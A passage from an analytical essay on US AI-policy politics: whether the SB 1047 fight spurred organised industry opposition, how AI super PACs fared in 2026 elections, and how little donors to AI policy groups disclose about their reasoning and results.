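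The firm also had many other bills to oppose. Fortune (2024) reported that the computer scientist Dawn Song counted about 600 state AI bills in a year, and that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, called SB 1047 the worst of them because it made developers liable. Without SB 1047, the firm would probably still have fought state laws, but perhaps less hard.

The creation of Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helped fund, has more immediate explanations than the fight over SB 1047. Fortune (2025) covered the group's plans in August 2025, eleven months after the SB 1047 veto but only eight weeks after the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws. The group hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC the firm had also funded. The SB 1047 fight could still have contributed indirectly by making a federal ban on state AI laws seem more urgent.

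The fight also helped the bill's supporters, so whether it did more harm than good is a separate question. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favoured the bill, reported that Californians supported it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, and that left-wing magazines had become friendlier to AI safety. The blog relied on anonymous sources from the losing side, so votes in California's Assembly are better evidence. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49–15 and SB 53 by 59–7 a year later. SB 53 was milder, so the comparison doesn't show that opposition had weakened, but even if the opposition had grown stronger, it did not stop the bill. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too.

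The opponents' election spending has not clearly worked either. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and its pro-safety rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-sponsor. Bores lost, but said the money had drawn attention to AI. In June, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return across 35 elections.

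*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash of their own. Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), though they may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

There is moderate evidence that the SB 1047 fight led opponents to organise sooner than they otherwise would have, but only weak evidence that it made AI safety laws less likely overall. Any serious first bill would probably have had a similar effect, so a funder who wanted to avoid provoking opposition would have had to put off pushing for binding rules altogether. Andreessen Horowitz's political budgets from early 2024 would help test whether the bill sped up the opposition. If the firm had planned to hire state lobbyists before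 it heard of the bill, SB 1047 would be much less to blame.

### What donors disclose

Donors to AI policy work usually disclose how much they gave and for what purpose, but much less about their reasoning. For example, Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of Leading the Future, wanted to support politicians who understand the promise of AI, its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said, according to Fortune. That doesn't explain how the firm would know whether its money had worked.

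The same is often true of donors who want more regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content, and that its application form gave a budget of $100,000 a month. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, disclosed in a funding appeal that it had received grants of $200,000 and $1.435 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it did not explain what had persuaded the fund to give.

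Smaller donors sometimes treat a large grant as evidence of quality. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025) quoted another writer's notes on groups that lobby for AI safety. The notes called Americans for Responsible Innovation "likely the safest bet" because Open Philanthropy had given it large grants, but added that the grants also left it less short of money. If Open Philanthropy had misjudged the group, donors who followed this advice would have repeated the mistake.

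A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the US tax code, is a non-profit that can lobby freely and need not name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that one such group, Public First Action, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs while campaigning for AI companies to be more transparent. On the other side of the AI policy debate, Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. When donors are hidden, an evaluator can't tell whether two groups that praise each other's work have the same backer.

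None of these disclosures estimates how much a grant changed a bill's chance of passing, or lists the applicants the donor turned down. They also don't report failures alongside successes, so a donor with four successes out of 20 grants could describe only the four.
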